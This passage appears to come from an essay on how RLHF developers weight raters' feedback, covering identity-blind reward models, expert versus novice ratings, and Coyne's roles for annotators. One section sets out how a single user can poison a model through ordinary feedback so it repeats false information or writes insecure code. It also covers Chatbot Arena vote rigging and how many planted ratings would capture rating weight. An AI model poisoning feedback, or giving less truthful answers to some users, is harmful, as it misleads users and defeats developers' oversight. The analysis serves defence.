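A developer could hide the user's identity from the reward model by having another language model rewrite users' messages before the reward model scores the answers. For example, a patient might ask whether ibuprofen is all right with their blood pressure pills, while a pharmacist asks about combining NSAIDs with ACE inhibitors, and both messages would become the same plain question. The reward model would then have to give each style of answer one score for both users, so a high enough weight on the pharmacists' ratings would favour the candid style for patients too.

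Some personal details have to stay in the reward model's input because they change the right answer. In Yousefi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 mentioned prescription drugs for quitting smoking in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to middle-aged and retired users. US regulators haven't approved those drugs for adolescents, so there is a good reason for the difference, even though it looks like unequal treatment. Without the user's age, a reward model might train the language model to recommend the drugs to everyone.

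In a related method, Demir and colleagues swapped words such as "she" and "he" so that the reward model could score the answers to both prompts as if they were for the same person, and penalised differences in the average score. The gap between groups still grew, but more slowly. Expertise would be harder to handle because novices and experts often ask different questions, and rewording a patient's question wouldn't make it one that a pharmacist would ask.

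For those questions, the developer could pay experts to rate some of the answers that novices receive. The reward model would then have competent judgements of answers to patients as well as to pharmacists. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about outside annotators, so it can't adapt its answers to their individual weaknesses.

The developer should also test whether the finished model answers users differently, because a model that misleads 2% of its users can still have high average accuracy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a test in which a grader asks the model the same question again without the personal details and compares the substance of the two answers.

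Instructions can reduce the differences without further training. Akpinar and colleagues told the models to answer questions objectively, which generally made their accuracy depend less on who was asking. Yousefi and colleagues listed core facts that every user should receive when relevant. This narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults in mentions of prescription drugs by 25 to 62 percentage points but had mixed effects on how much information the models gave overall.

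### Influence in few hands

The weight of 21 in the earlier example gives a tenth of the raters 70% of the influence. This reduces the effective sample size and makes it valuable to be taken for an expert. A company that sells a supplement would have a reason to make its staff sound like doctors, and the pasted jargon that Cao and Huang warn about may be enough to do that.

False experts could do considerable damage even if their ratings counted no more than anyone else's. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user with no special access could use ordinary feedback to make a model repeat false information to other users, including invented facts and fake financial news. The same method could make the model write insecure code. A few hundred interactions were enough, and the model's general abilities hardly changed, so ordinary tests would not have revealed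 the problem.

Hillel and colleagues used small models and small training sets. The planted ratings made up a much larger share of their data than one person could contribute to a major chatbot's. However, they cite other research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. If so, a large dataset would offer less protection than it seems to.

Public rankings are also vulnerable to dishonest votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations, based on about 1.7 million past votes, showing that hundreds of dishonest new votes could raise a model's position. The simulations tested a leaderboard rather than training, but both rely on votes from strangers.

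Giving experts' ratings more weight makes planted ratings less effective when expert status is hard to fake, but more effective when it is easy to fake. Suppose a topic has 1,000 honest ratings, 100 of them from experts whose ratings each count 21 times as much as an ordinary user's. With equal weights, someone who wanted to control a tenth of the total weight would need to add about 111 ratings. With the expert weighting, they would need about 333 if the developer treated them as an ordinary user, but only 16 if it treated them as an expert.

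Basing large weights on a tested record or a verified qualification is safer than basing them on how someone writes. But a person could still rate honestly until they had earned a high weight, then use it to promote a falsehood. Real experts can also have an interest in the answer. For example, a doctor rating an answer about a drug might own shares in the company that makes it.

Limiting how much weight one person's ratings can carry on a topic would reduce the possible damage, but the developer would need to know which ratings came from the same person. This conflicts with the practice of separating feedback from user IDs. The developer could also have independent experts review any highly weighted rating that would change what the model presents as fact. This would be affordable if such ratings were rare, and it would catch honest mistakes as well as dishonest ratings.

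### Blind spots and tastes that experts share

Developers can tell from the ratings that a label is doubtful when experts disagree, as they often do, but not when the experts share a blind spot. For example, engineers may all approve a security guide that assumes readers control their own phones. The abuse survivors in Prakash and colleagues' study would probably have caught this mistake.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, connects this to standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social positions affect what they can know. When annotators judge whether an answer could cause harm, often only people in the relevant situation can anticipate how it would affect them. Coyne concludes that for these judgements, having a varied group of annotators matters more than having one that mirrors the population. He also notes that excluding a group from such judgements can wrong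 its members by treating them as if they had no knowledge to contribute.

Personal experience can make someone competent to judge an answer. An abuse survivor may be unable to tell whether a VPN removes spyware but be the best judge of whether changing a password would alert the abuser. A developer who estimated competence only from qualifications or technical vocabulary would give the survivor's rating little weight on both points.

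Experts may also prefer answers that other people can't use. Suppose a technical answer is right 95% of the time, but only 60% of novices can follow it. A plain answer is right 90% of the time, and 90% of novices can follow it. Novices would then do the right thing 57% of the time with the technical answer and 81% of the time with the plain one. Experts who judge only correctness would choose the technical answer, and training on their choices would leave novices worse off on average.

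Giving expert ratings more weight could make answers worse for other users even if every answer were correct. A pharmacist may prefer a reply that omits the warning signs of an overdose, having already learned them. If the pharmacist's rating has a large weight and the model can't tell who is asking, patients may get answers without those warnings. Hiding the user's identity from the model would make this problem worse, although it prevents the model from being less truthful with patients than with experts.

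Training for correctness separately from clarity would help, because experts would then judge only correctness. But asking novices whether an answer seems clear may not be enough, since they can misunderstand it without noticing. A developer could instead ask novices what they would do next, and have an expert check whether their plan is safe.

### Evidence, preference and authority

Whether knowledge should give a rating more weight depends on what the rating is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. In the evidence role, they help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, they have a right to decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it affects.

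The first three columns of the next table follow Coyne's recommendations, and the last shows what they imply for weighting.

| Question | Role of the rating | Suitable raters | Should knowledge add weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dose correct? | Evidence of a fact | People who know the subject | Yes |
| Is this phrase offensive? | Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Only knowledge of the community |
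| Should the model take sides in a political controversy? | Authority | A random, representative panel | No |
| Should the usual tone be excited or neutral? | Extension | People who apply the developer's policy well | Only knowledge of the policy |

Weighting by rater competence suits the question about the dose but poorly suits the political question, even when that question involves a fact. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that there is a correct answer, but argues that democratic input should decide whether the model gives it. A historian knows more than most people about the election but has no greater right to decide what a chatbot should refuse to discuss.

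Screening raters against gold labels makes sense for questions about doses, but for political questions it would remove people who disagree with whoever wrote the labels. If a developer then described the result as the public's decision, it would be claiming a legitimacy that its method had undermined. Coyne warns that developers can use such claims to shift responsibility for harm onto annotators while keeping most of the control themselves.

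Coyne writes about annotators, and most users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have an even weaker claim to represent the public. They choose whether to rate, and people who use a chatbot all day can rate far more answers than people who rarely open it. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, found that the design encouraged individual reactions and discouraged discussion between users. The study's survey respondents mostly gave feedback about the system's performance, although OpenAI had also asked about risks and harms. Probably few of them thought they were voting on how the model should treat everyone.

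Users have authority over what they want for themselves. If someone finds an answer too long, an expert who thinks the length is ideal can't overrule them about their own conversation. This becomes a problem when the developer uses that complaint to change the answers other people get. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted complaints by treating wrong mathematics, dangerous advice and broken code as errors for everyone, but a request for bullet points or a poem as a matter of taste. A developer could use a similar division to decide which complaints to weight by the rater's competence.

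There is a good case for equal weights. They are simple and easy to explain, and the developer doesn't have to decide whose judgement counts, a decision that could favour people with more education or money. Large groups can also be very accurate. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, more often than an expert who is right 95% of the time.

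But when people are usually wrong, the theorem implies that the majority is even more likely to be wrong than any one of them. If each of the 101 people is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Shared errors also violate the assumption that people judge independently, and most chatbot answers have only one rater. The case for weighting raters equally on factual questions therefore depends on conditions that deployment feedback rarely meets.

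Equal weights may also fail to respect novices' wishes. A patient who approves a wrong dose presumably wanted the correct one, and has no right to have the mistake passed on to other patients. Giving a pharmacist's rating more weight on the dose serves what the patient wanted. But this argument doesn't justify giving the pharmacist more say over whether the answer should be blunt or gentle, or how much risk a patient should accept for less pain.

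Coyne recommends separating these questions and collecting ratings differently for each, but he acknowledges that this doesn't settle how to combine the results. In the earlier formula that adds correctness to predicted approval, someone has to choose c, the value of a correct answer relative to a pleasing one. A pharmacist can say how dangerous a wrong dose is, but that doesn't determine how much comfort or convenience users should give up to avoid it.
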